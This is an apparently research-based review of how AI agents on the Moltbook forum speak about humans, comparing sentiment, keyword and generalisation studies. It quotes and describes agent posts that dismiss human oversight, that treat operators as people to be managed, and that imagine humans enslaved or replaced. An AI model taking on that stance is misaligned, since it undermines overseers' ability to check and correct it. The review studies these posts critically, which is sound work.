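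A persona could also be responsible, since the operator may have written contempt for humans into SOUL.md or told the agent to be provocative. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Feng and others, which found that Moltbook agents were often "knowledge-driven rather than persona-aligned". This is some reason to doubt that personas explain most of the talk, but a few SOUL.md files could still account for the most hostile posts.

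The least dramatic possibility is that agents say "humans" to mean the people they work for, because two agents with different operators can't use "my human" to refer to both. Ordinary speakers also use general words for specific groups. In Neufeld and colleagues' example, "There was rhubarb in the pie. Everyone developed a rash", "everyone" means those who ate the pie. On Moltbook, "people" often referred to other agents, so Xu and colleagues had to discard sentences whose only label was that word.

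The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What claims about humans should depend on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Induction from the operator | how the operator behaves, and how much of it the agent has on record | agents with kind, harsh or no operators make the same claims |
| Repetition of training text | the model and the genre of the discussion | claims change when only the operator's behaviour changes |
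| A persona | SOUL.md and the operator's instructions | agents with default files make the same claims as agents with hostile ones |
| Need for a common noun | whether the agent is talking with agents that have other operators | the agent applies the claim to people who have never run an agent |

A post can have more than one cause. An operator's instruction might make an agent complain, the agent's training might shape how it complains, and a real request for a shorter summary might be what it complains about. Experiments that vary how an agent is treated can isolate the operator's contribution if they keep the model and persona fixed.

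Induction and the common noun are harder to tell apart, because both predict complaints about things operators do, such as ignoring logs or changing instructions. The simplest test is to ask the agent about a farmer who has never used a computer. An agent that has generalised to all humans should expect the farmer to have its operator's faults, while an agent that only needed a word for operators should not.

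## How often agents mention humans, and in what tone

Most posts on Moltbook are not about people. The ones that mention people tend to be neutral or friendly, and in the most direct count, about half a percent were anti-human. Research groups got these results by downloading the site in bulk and analyzing it with software, so they cover far more than the few dozen posts that became famous. The figures are still rough, because software often misinterprets jokes and every group counted something different.

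### "My human"

In the site's first three and a half days, 12,026 messages contained the phrase "my human", about 9.4% of those Holtz downloaded. Comments make up 89% of the download, so the figure mainly describes replies. It also includes exact duplicates, which made up about a third of the messages. Seven texts accounted for 16% of all messages. Removing the duplicates could raise or lower the figure. It would rise to about 14% if none of them contained "my human".

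Agents often use the phrase "my human" without showing how they regard their operator. In one post, titled "Night thoughts from an AI agent", the agent writes "My human is sleeping" only to explain why it has time to build things. Moltbook's topic suggestions, which use "your human", probably made the phrase more common.

Holtz's second figure is much larger, with 37.6% of unique messages containing at least one "human relations" keyword. The keywords are "human", "owner", "operator", "creator", "user", "master", "partner", "friend" and "colleague". The count therefore includes bug reports that mention a user and greetings in which one agent calls another a friend. The same method put 68.1% of messages under "identity", using a list that includes "think" and "feel". An AI assistant drew up these lists after reading samples, and Holtz describes the results as exploratory.

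The list also misses some messages, such as those that refer to an operator only by name or as "my boss". But words like "user" and "friend" are so common that the figure is almost certainly too high. The share of messages that mention a person is probably between 9.4% and 37.6%.

### How many posts are about people

A post can mention humans without having them as its topic. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimated the topics of 106,136 English posts published by 4 February. (A different Li wrote *The Moltbook Illusion*.) Software converted each post's title into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped similar titles into 150 clusters. Two researchers read keywords and sample posts from each cluster and sorted the clusters into six themes.

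The smallest theme was helping humans, with 5,736 posts, or 5.4% of the total. One of these posts asked other agents for upvotes so that "my human" could find a girlfriend. The largest theme was the agents' own consciousness and identity, at 30.9%, followed by code and infrastructure at 22.0%, crypto and trading at 18.0%, greetings and community rituals at 15.7%, and security at 8.0%.

Each post gets only one theme, so the 5.4% figure leaves out many posts that mention an operator. A post containing the lines "I just became chii. Not because my human named me" was classified under consciousness. Another, by an agent whose human had sent it to find out how other agents were doing, was classified under greetings.

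Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, came closer to asking whom posts are about. They collected 361,605 posts from 27 January to 18 February, and their software found 733 substantive topics in the English ones. Claude then sorted the topics into four groups: human society and culture (10.0%), relations between AI and humans (6.7%), agents themselves (10.4%), and outside subjects such as finance (73%).

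These are shares of topics, so a topic with 50 posts counts as much as one with thousands. When Dube and colleagues weighted the topics by number of posts, the share about agents themselves doubled to 21.3% and the share about outside subjects fell to 62.9%. That leaves about 16% for the two human groups together.

This 16% is not very reliable, because Claude saw only a short label and ten keywords for each topic. Its answers were consistent, agreeing 89.8% of the time when it was asked twice in different words. But when three members of the research team read 200 of the posts, their majority verdict matched the software's only 35.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was just 0.09. The three readers didn't agree well with each other either, with a kappa of about 0.3, so part of the problem is that the categories overlap. For example,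 a post about an agent's memory of its operator could reasonably go under agents or under relations with humans.

*Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 44,376 posts from before 1 February into categories, none of which was for posts about people. Socialising made up 32.4% of the posts, abstract opinions 20.3%, technology 11.8% and agents' identity 11.1%.

### Positive, neutral and negative posts

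*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) used a sentiment classifier on about 232,000 posts from 27 January to 7 February, and reports that 66.6% were neutral, 19.5% positive and 13.9% negative. *Risk Assessment Report* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026), an earlier analysis from the Norwegian research institute Simula, covered 19,802 posts from 28 to 31 January and found 66.6% positive, 19.1% neutral and 14.3% negative. The negative shares are similar, but the positive and neutral shares are nearly reversed.

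Differences in method probably explain most of this. Riegler and Gautam averaged the scores of two tools that rely on lists of positive and negative words, and called a post positive if it scored above 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1. A short greeting containing "happy" easily scores above 0.1, as does an advertisement for "the greatest memecoin", a message that Holtz found 2,050 times. Brach and colleagues used a language model trained to rate whole texts. Li and colleagues used another trained model on posts from nearly the same period as Brach's, and also found that about two thirds were neutral, with 25.4% positive and 9.9% negative.

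None of these percentages measures what agents think of humans. A complaint about a failed login counts as negative even though it isn't about humans, and a call for the end of humanity can count as positive if the language is cheerful. The closest measure of tone towards operators comes from Li and colleagues, who found that 52.8% of posts on the theme of helping humans were positive and 7.6%, or about 440 posts, were negative. This is weaker evidence of affection than it looks, because the theme consists of posts about being helpful. A complaint about an operator who ignores the agent's work could easily have been classified under another theme.

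Similarly, Riegler and Gautam list blesstheirhearts, a submolt devoted to fond stories, among the most positive communities, with an average score of 0.41 compared with 0.26 for the whole site.

Classifiers that look for particular emotions disagree even more. Brach and colleagues found anger to be the top emotion in 63 posts, or 0.03%, and fear in 258. Li and colleagues found anger in 1.59% of posts, about 50 times the share. One reason is that the first classifier chooses among 28 labels, including annoyance and disapproval, while the second has seven. The first would probably label an agent's grumbling about its human as annoyance, and the second might label it as anger. Before the analysis, Brach and colleagues also blanked 91 pieces of text that contained slurs. Most may have been comments, but with only 63 angry posts, leaving out even a few would noticeably change the count.

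Fear makes up about 9% of the posts that aren't neutral in Li and colleagues' study, but about 40% in Dube and colleagues'. The gap is hard to explain because both describe using a DistilRoBERTa model trained on six collections of human text. Dube and colleagues' data run two weeks longer, but it seems unlikely that agents became that much more fearful in that time.

### Can a classifier read a joke?

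Many of the best-known posts about operators are jokes, but none of these studies tested its classifier on such jokes. The complaint about the 47-page PDF depends on understatement, so a classifier could easily mistake it for a neutral report about a document. "Anyone know how to sell your human?" uses the upbeat language of advertising, so it might be rated positive. Affectionate teasing could be rated negative, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

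The limited testing suggests caution. Dube and colleagues' emotion classifier matched the majority of human readers on 50.5% of posts, a kappa of 0.22. Most disagreements were between neutral and either fear or joy. In a check of about 210 posts labelled as fearful, 19.5% were about existential anxiety, 13.8% expressed uncertainty, 6.2% concerned a technical risk, and only seven posts were apocalyptic. Dube and colleagues conclude that the classifier, which was trained on human writing, mistakes the hedging style of language models for fear. They advise treating its labels as descriptions of style.

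Topic software also has trouble with humour. It filed a joke post from the submolt shitposts, which lists the "Stages of being a new agent", under "Governance & Moderation". In the list, the agent wakes up, reads 14 files, and learns that it has a soul "and it's in a .md file". On its first task, it confidently gives its human the wrong port number and loses all credibility within 40 seconds.

A large language model can probably do better. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label posts on a scale with a separate level, "edgy", for irony, exaggeration and mild provocation, and it put 8.4% of posts there. But people also find this distinction hard to make. Agreement between the two researchers who designed the scale started at a kappa of 0.44 and reached 0.75 only after they discussed their disagreements and relabelled the same posts.

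### Counts of hostility

*From praising us to planning our downfall*, in Tom's Guide, describes "a significant number of posts" about eliminating humans, in which agents call people "meat bags" or "garbage". In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) tried to count such posts with a keyword search of 137,485 posts from 28 January to 5 February. They found 646 anti-human posts (0.47%) and 13,644 pro-human posts (9.92%), while nearly 90% were neither.

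The finding that anti-human posts are rare is more reliable than the study's ratio of 21 pro-human posts to every anti-human one. The ratio depends on how broad the two keyword lists are, since a longer list of friendly words would raise it even if the posts stayed the same. A keyword search also can't distinguish a manifesto from a post that quotes it to disagree, and it misses dry complaints. Zhang and colleagues describe the anti-human posts as "often satirical" but don't count the satirical ones. Even if the search missed nine out of ten anti-human posts, their true share would still be below 5%.

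Riegler and Gautam sound far more alarmed. They rate the site's overall risk as critical and warn about the spread of anti-human ideology. But they count only "7+" instances of harmful content among 19,802 posts, and that category combines offensive usernames with anti-human manifestos. Two of their four popular examples are doubtful. One is Shellraiser's declaration that it was king. The other is "We Did Not Come Here to Obey", whose full title begins with the name of a crypto coin, $SHIPYARD, according to Jiang and colleagues.

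The examples seemed important mainly because of their votes. The "TOTAL PURGE" manifesto, by an agent called evil, had a score of 65,306 in Riegler and Gautam's report but 190 in Zhang and colleagues' study, which uses data from the same monitoring project. Moltbook may have removed fake votes between the two counts, but neither study explains the difference.

Jiang and colleagues' toxicity labels give the highest figures, and they are easy to misread:

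- 73.0% safe
- 8.4% edgy
- 10.4% toxic, meaning insults, harassment or hate speech
- 6.7% manipulative
- 1.4% malicious, which includes scams and attempts to steal passwords

The study has no separate label for hostility to humans. Its example of a toxic post is one agent mocking another, the self-proclaimed king KingMolt. The manipulative level includes anti-human rhetoric, but also love-bombing, appeals to fear and demands for obedience. The example of a manipulative post invites agents to join a church whose members "shall be spared" when Skynet rises, apparently to sell them a token.

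The last three levels add up to 18.6% of posts. *When Agents Talk* reports almost the same share, 18.28%, for toxic, manipulative or malicious material. That study covered more than 228,000 posts over 17 days, according to BriefGlance's *AI's Shadow Network*. The match supports the claim that nearly a fifth of early posts were unpleasant or dangerous. Much of that material targeted other agents and their operators' passwords, so the share doesn't measure contempt for people.

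### Why the figures differ

| What the study counted | Share | Out of | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "my human" | 9.4% | posts and comments, with copies | 27–31 January | Holtz |
| any of nine words, including "user" and "friend" | 37.6% | unique posts and comments | 27–31 January | Holtz |
| helping humans as the main theme | 5.4% | English posts | to 4 February | Li and colleagues |
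| humans, or relations between AI and humans | 16.7% | topics | 27 January–18 February | Dube and colleagues |
| pro-human keywords | 9.9% | posts | 28 January–5 February | Zhang and colleagues |
| anti-human keywords | 0.47% | posts | 28 January–5 February | Zhang and colleagues |
| negative tone, whatever the subject | 13.9% | posts | 27 January–7 February | Brach and colleagues |
| toxic, manipulative or malicious, whatever the target | 18.6% | posts | to 31 January | Jiang and colleagues |

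The studies differ in how they treat spam as well as in what they measure. Jiang and colleagues found a group of 4,535 nearly identical posts, about a tenth of their data, that a single agent had published seconds apart. Their spam category contains only 1,496 posts, so at least 3,000 of the near-copies must be in other categories. If those 3,000 all received the same toxicity label, one agent accounts for almost seven percentage points of that label's share of posts, as much as the entire share labeled manipulative.

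Spam can also change which emotion is most common. In Dube and colleagues' full data, fear made up 42.6% of the posts and comments that weren't neutral, more than any other emotion. When they removed promotional messages, stock replies and other content with little substance, fear fell to 25.3% and joy became the most common, at 34.1%.

Dube and colleagues classed 47.9% of comments as having little substance, compared with 4.7% of posts. Comments were also friendlier in a small undated sample used by Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*. They rated 49% of comments positive and 5% negative, compared with 37% and 8% of posts. Polite agreement is the standard reply on Moltbook, so studies that pool posts and comments will tend to find a warmer tone than studies of posts alone.

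Sentiment also depends on the dates sampled. Riegler and Gautam report that average sentiment fell by 43% in 72 hours, from 0.454 on 28 January to 0.257 on 31 January, but the first figure is a weak starting point because the site had only a few dozen posts that day. Once thousands of agents had arrived, the average barely moved, from 0.266 on 30 January to 0.257 the next day. Zhang and colleagues describe a much steeper fall, from 0.62 to about 0.10 within 48 hours. Neither result shows that agents turned against people, because the newcomers also posted spam and token advertisements. Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* reports that spam and crypto content increased after the first days. Every count in the table ends by 18 February, so none covers the forum after Meta bought it in March.

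### The typical post

Agents on Moltbook plotted against humans or complained about them less often than someone who had seen only screenshots would expect. Zhang and colleagues found anti-human keywords in about 0.5% of posts and pro-human keywords in about 10%. The rest were mostly greetings, token advertisements, notes on code, and reflections on the agent's own memory or consciousness.

These studies can't show whether agents are kinder about people than people are. Brach and colleagues write that Moltbook is less confrontational than human social networks, but they rely on earlier research for the human side of that comparison. They had a Reddit sample of the same size, but they used it to train a model and didn't run the sentiment classifier on it. Dube and colleagues list the lack of a matched human forum among their limitations, and Ting and colleagues reject such comparisons because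 agents have different motives from people.

A useful comparison would apply the same classifier and spam filter to a forum where employees discuss their bosses and customers. The 13.9% of negative posts might look low beside such a forum, but the 0.47% might not, because few employees make comparable calls for abolition.

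## What agents say about humans as a category

*How Agents Represent Humans*, by Xu and colleagues, is the most direct study of how Moltbook agents describe humans as a group. An agent can mention "my human" without claiming anything about humans in general, so the study searched more than a million posts for sentences that generalise and examined what each one attributes to people. It found that when agents judge humans, they mostly judge competence and usually find it lacking. But sentences like these appear in very few posts.

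### From a million posts to 10,943 sentences

Xu and colleagues took 1,084,831 posts and 1,111,020 comments from a public archive run by researchers at Simula. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) describes the archive's software, which requests the newest posts from Moltbook every two minutes and never posts anything.

A search then looked for sentences that used a word for humans in one of four kinds of pattern:

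- a general statement, such as "humans are..." or "humans tend to..."
- an explanation, such as "humans are shaped by..."
- a denial, such as "humans don't..." or "humans rarely..."
- a question, such as "why do humans always...?"

This produced 17,343 candidate sentences from 14,729 posts. Many weren't generalisations, so GPT-5.1 checked each one in the context of its post, with instructions to reject one-off events, mentions of humans as part of a workflow, and stereotypes that the agent repeated only to disagree with them. A rhetorical question counted if it assumed some human trait. GPT-5.1 accepted 10,943 sentences (63%), including 82% of the denials but only 25% of the questions.

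These rules exclude most of what made the famous screenshots funny. They count "humans never read past the summary" but not "My human asked for a shorter summary", which describes one event. They also treat "humans", "most people" and "many humans" alike, as claims about humans in general, so the results don't distinguish generic claims from those qualified with "most" or "many".

Xu and colleagues discard sentences that refer to humans only as "people", which avoids many errors but may also bias the results. Writers tend to prefer "humans" to "people" when drawing a contrast with machines, and people are likely to look worse in that contrast on speed and memory.

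GPT-5.1 assigned each accepted sentence one main dimension. Morality covers honesty, fairness and harm, while friendliness covers kindness, politeness and cooperation. Competence covers ability and reliability, and autonomy covers whether humans control their own decisions. Xu and colleagues call the 5,248 claims on these four dimensions evaluative. The other 5,695 were descriptive claims that fitted none of the four, such as "Humans crave attention". GPT-5.1 also marked every claim as positive, negative or neutral.

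### How reliable the labels are

Three undergraduates who had never read Moltbook labelled 280 of the sentences using the same instructions. GPT-5.1 agreed with their majority about as often as the students agreed with one another:

| Question | Students with one another | GPT-5.1 with the student majority |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence generalise about humans? | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| Which dimension? | 75.3% | 75.6% |
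| Positive, negative or neutral? | 80.4% | 88.2% |

This is much better than the results from the topic and emotion software used in earlier studies of Moltbook. However, the test included only 50 sentences, out of 280, that GPT-5.1 had initially rejected, so it gives little indication of how many real generalisations the model rejected. It also doesn't cover sentences that the search missed.

The boundary between evaluative and descriptive claims is the least certain. When Xu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro label sentences, most of its disagreements with GPT-5.1 over dimensions were at this boundary. "Humans don't care" could be a complaint about coldness or a remark about motivation. A different model or a slightly different prompt could easily shift the nearly even split between 5,248 evaluative and 5,695 descriptive claims.

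The search patterns also affect the results, because a sentence that begins "humans don't" is more likely to be a criticism than one that begins "humans are". About two thirds of the evaluative sentences that matched a denial pattern were negative claims about competence, compared with about half for each of the other three kinds of pattern. The denial patterns therefore make agents look somewhat more critical, but competence would still come first without them.

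The negative claims about competence come from many accounts rather than a few prolific ones. The busiest account wrote 4.2% of them, and the top ten wrote 17.1%. The effective number of authors is 175, compared with 251 for all the generalisations.

### What agents criticise

Competence accounts for 68.5% of the evaluative claims, and negative claims about competence alone make up 53.4%. Xu and colleagues' counts by search pattern give a breakdown for all four dimensions, but the percentages are approximate because a sentence that matches two patterns counts twice.

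| Dimension | Share of evaluative claims | Negative | Positive | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 69% | 79% | 13% | humans are slow, forget things and can't check an agent's work |
| Autonomy | 13% | 63% | 12% | humans think they are free but are predictable and easily led |
| Morality | 9% | 76% | 20% | humans demand honesty from agents and lie themselves |
| Friendliness | 9% | 50% | 31% | humans expect service but give no care or trust in return |

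Xu and colleagues looked for typical complaints by finding words that were unusually common in the negative claims on one dimension compared with the other three. For competence, these included "can't", "slow", "notice" and "forget". This method picks out the words that distinguish each dimension from the others, but the most common complaint on a dimension could be less distinctive.

Many of the complaints about competence concern supervision. Agents write that humans can't understand, verify or keep up with what an agent does, and some use this as a reason to doubt human oversight. The complaints about autonomy often accuse people of the same thing AI is accused of. For example, one agent writes that the humans who run the agents "are also being run".

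Complaints that humans are unfriendly most closely match the ungrateful boss in the screenshots, but they make up at most about 280 of nearly 11,000 generalisations. The data excludes complaints about individual operators, so it doesn't show how often agents call their own operators ungrateful. It does suggest that agents who complain about their own operator's manners seldom go on to say that humans in general are cold or rude.

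A claim can also be labeled negative without being hostile or unfair. One of Xu and colleagues' examples is "Humans are surprisingly bad at source memory". People do often misremember where they learned something, which psychologists call a source-monitoring error. A psychology lecturer could say the same sentence to a class without seeming contemptuous of people.

Some of the praise concerns the same subjects as the criticism. One positive claim about autonomy was that AI matters but humans are "the decisive factor". Agents also made several hundred positive claims about competence, more than about any other dimension. So competence seems to be what agents talk about when they assess humans, whether favorably or not.

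The subjects of the posts help explain this. Xu and colleagues used software to identify topics in posts that mention both humans and agents, and settled on 12 overlapping topics. Several are about work, including code review, security, automation tools and the time or money an agent saves. Humans often appear in these as users, customers or the people who must approve an action. An agent discussing whether a person should approve every change has more reason to mention how quickly and carefully people check things than whether they are kind.

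### Descriptions with no clear verdict

About 85% of the descriptive claims are neutral, 13% negative and 2% positive. The largest group, 31.4%, is about how humans understand or interpret things, for example that they assume memory makes a person who they are. Another 23.4% are about habits and culture, and 16.5% are about bodies, mortality or what kind of beings humans are. Claims about desires (13.1%) and emotions (10.3%) are less common.

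Only 275 claims, or 4.8%, are mainly about humans' role in relation to agents or other systems, such as "Humans treat us as assistants". Agents are much more likely to describe humans the way an essay on human nature might, as when one wrote that people have been debating consciousness "for millennia".

The 85% neutral share depends partly on GPT-5.1's instructions not to count a description as negative just because it was unpleasant or portrayed humans as vulnerable. The rule is reasonable, since "humans die" is not an insult. But some readers would take "Humans crave attention" as a criticism, and counting such descriptions as negative would lower the neutral share.

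### A large share of a small number

Xu and colleagues also tracked how negative the claims were over time, and the negative share stayed between 40% and 46%. This is a share of the sentences that generalise about humans, including descriptive ones, not of everything agents write about humans. The counts by search pattern confirm that descriptive claims are included, since about 74% of evaluative claims and 13% of descriptive claims are negative, which works out at 42% for the two together.

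The same result can therefore sound mild or alarming, depending on the denominator. Three quarters of agents' evaluative claims about humans are negative, as are about two fifths of all their generalisations about humans. To find how much of Moltbook these negative claims make up, we need to divide by the number of posts.

| What the figure counts | Number | Largest possible share of the 1,084,831 posts |
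|---|---|---|
| Posts with a candidate sentence | 14,729 | 1.4% |
| Sentences that generalise about humans | 10,943 | 1.0% |
| Negative generalisations, if 46% are negative | about 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Negative claims about competence | about 2,800 | 0.3% |

The shares in the lower three rows are calculated as if every sentence came from a different post. Some posts contain several of these sentences, so the true shares are lower. At least 99.5% of the posts contain none of the negative generalisations that Xu and colleagues identified.

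The last two figures are close to the 0.47% of posts in which Zhang and colleagues found anti-human keywords, but mostly by coincidence, because they measure different things. A remark about source memory is a negative generalisation but isn't anti-human, and a call to overthrow humanity might make no general claim about what humans are like.

However, the denominator may be too large, because Xu and colleagues removed crypto posts from their candidates but apparently not from the total of 1,084,831 posts. Gautam and colleagues classed 64.1% of the posts in the archive as crypto-related. If the same share applies here, about 389,000 posts remain, of which up to 3.8% contain a candidate sentence and up to 1.3% contain a negative generalisation. These figures better estimate what someone who skips the token advertisements would see, although the filter behind the 64.1% is broad and probably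 catches some ordinary posts that mention a wallet or a token.

Xu and colleagues' total is also puzzlingly low, and they don't explain why. It is less than half the 2,615,098 posts that Gautam and colleagues count up to 14 April, only days after Xu and colleagues' data end. Removing every crypto-related post from the larger total would leave about 940,000, which doesn't match either.

The search must also have missed some claims, because its patterns are in English and can't match sentences that say "they" or "my species' creators" instead of "humans". But even if it found only one relevant post in three, posts with a candidate sentence would make up about 4% of the total, or 11% excluding crypto posts. Agents on Moltbook generalise about humans occasionally and condemn them less often.

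The steady share of negative claims over time is weak evidence about whether agents are growing more hostile. The share can stay at 43% while the number of negative claims doubles or halves, as long as the number of other claims changes in proportion.

### Are agents harder on humans than on agents?

Xu and colleagues didn't collect claims about agents to compare with the claims about humans, which they list as a limitation of the study. Agents on Moltbook write constantly about their own lost memories, failed tasks and security holes, so they might call agents unreliable as often as they call humans slow. If so, the 79% negative rate for competence would reflect the forum's general focus on problems rather than a low opinion of humans.

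An experiment outside Moltbook compared language models' trust in humans and algorithms, with conflicting results. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, from 1 to 100, for each of 27 tasks. Every model trusted the human more on average, by 5 to 31 points.

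The models then received ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and bet $100 on one of the two. The human was the better predictor in half of the trials, so choosing by results alone would have split the bets evenly. The models chose the algorithm more often on all six tasks, including 69.9% of the time for predictions of students' performance.

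The main results are from models available in mid-2024, so the size of the effect may be out of date. They are still a good reason not to treat a model's posts as its settled opinion of people. A model that writes on Moltbook that humans can't verify anything might rate human experts highly in a questionnaire, then act in a way that matches neither statement when it has to choose whose advice to follow.

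### Four kinds of hostile post

Xu and colleagues also describe a small set of posts that go beyond ordinary criticism. They found these by searching for posts that mentioned hostility to humans and then sorting the results by theme. This method can show what kinds of hostility exist on Moltbook, but not how common they are.

In some posts, agents treat their operators as people to be managed. They try to steer an operator's trust and attention rather than respect them, and they describe supervision as an annoyance. In other posts, agents dismiss human oversight as slow and inattentive, or as a pretense of control. Others describe humans as obsolete, held back by biology and due to hand over intellectual authority to machines. In the most extreme posts, agents call human control illegitimate and imagine humans enslaved, replaced or extinct.

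Posts that dismiss oversight matter most for safety because they resemble ordinary complaints about competence. An agent can easily go from "humans are slow to review changes" to "human review is worthless" without sounding malicious. A post about enslaving humanity is more shocking, but readers are much less likely to mistake it for practical advice.

The examples vary more than the categories suggest. The main example of managing an operator is written as an office joke about looking busy, and its author asks whether other agents do the same. Actually deceiving an operator this way would still be a problem, but nothing in the post shows that this happened. In one of the posts about obsolescence, an agent promises that artificial minds will lead humanity to "unprecedented heights" and explicitly denies being a threat. The post is condescending but expresses no wish to harm anyone.

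Two of the posts look as if they came from a persona or a template. The one that calls for enslaving humans mentions muskets, bugles and bayonet charges, and its retreating "gray lines" suggest a soldier in the American Civil War. An agent is unlikely to have picked up this voice from working as a personal assistant. The other, a post against human validation, contains the labels "Lore:" and "Engagement hook:", apparently left over from instructions for writing a provocative post. Those instructions may have come from the operator or from the agent itself.

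### Did the agents learn this from their operators?

Xu and colleagues warn that agents may generalise from one user to all humans, but they can't test this because the archive contains only what agents posted. When an agent writes that humans never check its work, the archive doesn't show whether its own operator does.

The memory experiments by Liang and colleagues offer indirect support, since agents carried lessons from one user's coding chores into unrelated everyday tasks. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of whether an agent wrongly applies one user's preference for brief writing to a whole team's report. Neither study measures what agents believe about people.

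Researchers could study the link between agents and their operators because most agents' profiles name an X account. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 10,659 agents with their owners' accounts and compared 43 features of their writing, including topics, emotions, moral language and punctuation. On 37 of the features, owners who scored higher tended to have agents that scored higher. The correlations were weak, with a median of about 0.07 and a maximum of 0.17, where 1 would mean that owners and agents ranked in exactly the same order. The study used at most ten tweets per owner, which probably makes the relationship look weaker than it is.

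This shows that agents slightly resemble their operators, not that they generalize from their operators to all humans. An agent with a curt operator might become curt itself without ever writing that humans are curt. A similar design could test the warning directly by checking whether agents with curt operators make that claim more often. It would need records of how operators talk to their agents, since someone can be charming on X and abrupt with an assistant.

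Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of the agents had revealed personal information about their owners on the forum, such as their occupation or health, that wasn't in the agents' public profiles. An agent could therefore base a claim about all humans on a real fact about its operator. Posts that contain both would be a good place to look for overgeneralisation, although a model can also write the general claim first and invent an anecdote to support it.

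Of the four explanations for claims about humans, induction from the operator fits the complaints about competence best, since an agent could encounter ignored logs and slow approvals at work. It fits the descriptive claims badly. An agent couldn't infer from one operator's behavior that humans have debated consciousness for thousands of years, so the model must have got that from its training text. The claim about source memory probably came from there too, since it sounds more like a textbook than like experience with one forgetful person.

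The complaints about competence also fit the idea that agents say "humans" simply because they need a word for the people they work for. One example in the study is "Most humans talk TO their AI agents, not WITH them". GPT-5.1 labelled this as a claim about humans in general, but it makes sense only for people who have AI agents. Nobody knows how many of the other claims are about operators. If many are, the study overstates how often agents judge humanity, and the agents would be generalizing less broadly from their own operators.

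A persona is the most natural explanation for the Civil War soldier and perhaps for much of the extreme hostility, but it accounts less well for thousands of mild remarks from hundreds of accounts, unless many operators happened to give their agents similar instructions.

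## How much of the talk was written or prompted by people

People influence every post on Moltbook to some extent, if only by setting up the agents. For a complaint about humans, it matters whether the operator typed it, asked for it, or had no idea that the agent would write it. Harlan Stewart, who traced the screenshots about private languages, told Fortune that the site mixed human writing, AI writing and "some kind of middle thing" in which AI writes about a topic that a person chose. The middle covers several different situations:

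| Human involvement | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by a person | a person writes the text and sends it under an agent's name | a reporter's test post |
| Topic dictated | a person tells the agent what to post about, or roughly what to say | the plan to "overthrow humanity" |
| Persona written | the operator puts a character or a grudge into SOUL.md | MJ Rathbun, the "scientific programming God" |
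| Suggested by the platform | Moltbook's instructions propose the topic | a story about helping "my human" |
| None beyond setup | the operator installs the agent with default files and leaves it alone | no famous post is known to qualify |

These forms of human influence can overlap. An operator may write a hostile persona, ignore the agent for a week, and then ask it for a manifesto. The resulting posts look much the same on the site.

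### Posting under an agent's name

The database flaw of late January is the clearest evidence that people could write as agents. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* made it public, based on the work of the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly, and Wiz found it independently. The code Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to its database. Such a key is harmless if the database has row-level security, which limits the records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set this up, so anyone could look up an agent's secret key and post as that agent. According to Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents*, 404 Media checked the database and confirmed that the agents' keys were there.

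Outsiders could also rewrite posts that agents had published. Wiz tested this by replacing the title and text of a live post. Moltbook hid the agents' keys at 23:29 UTC on 31 January, but it didn't block editing until 00:44 the next morning. A copy of a post from those days may therefore contain an outsider's words under an agent's name.

However, neither Wiz nor 404 Media identifies a complaint or manifesto that an intruder wrote. People could have exploited the flaw before 1 February, but nobody has published a count of how often they did.

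People could post without using the flaw, because anyone could register an agent and send posts with an ordinary web request. Wiz found that Moltbook had no way to check whether the sender was a model or a person with a script. Reece Rogers, a reporter at Wired, got onto the site by copying the commands that Moltbook gives to agents. A security professional later posed as a bot and wrote that the agents "didn't seem to notice a human among them", according to Slashdot's *A Security Researcher Went 'Undercover' on Moltbook*. This is weak evidence that agents can't recognise people, because most of the replies were spam and many attempts at conversation got no reply.

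O'Reilly went further and set up a verified account for Grok. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* (Field, 2026) reports that O'Reilly got the real Grok to repeat Moltbook's verification phrase on X, then controlled an account called Grok-1. Scott Alexander had guessed that someone used this trick for the fond post about Elon Musk. O'Reilly's test confirms that the trick works, though his account may not have been the one Alexander saw.

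O'Reilly suspected that people had scripted some of the most viral posts, but told Field that the amount of scripting was "close to impossible to measure". Posts reach Moltbook through a programming interface that does not record what produced the text.

### Measuring the gaps between posts

Li tried to measure it from the times of posts. The idea is that an agent on a heartbeat posts at fairly even intervals, while a person who tells it to post does so at odd moments. For each account, Li calculated the coefficient of variation:

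coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

Dividing by the mean puts agents with different schedules on the same scale. Suppose an agent posts five times, with gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The mean gap is 4 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours, so the coefficient is about 0.18. Another agent posts with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 22 hours. Its mean gap is 6 hours and its standard deviation is about 9.2 hours, so its coefficient is about 1.5.

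Li left out comments, because agents often write them in response to others, and ignored gaps of less than a second between posts, treating them as signs of duplicate submissions. Li also excluded accounts with fewer than five posts, which removed 82% of accounts and left 9,838.

| Coefficient | Li's label | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.3 | very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | regular | 926 | 9.4% |
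| 0.5 to 1 | mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1 to 2 | irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| above 2 | very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

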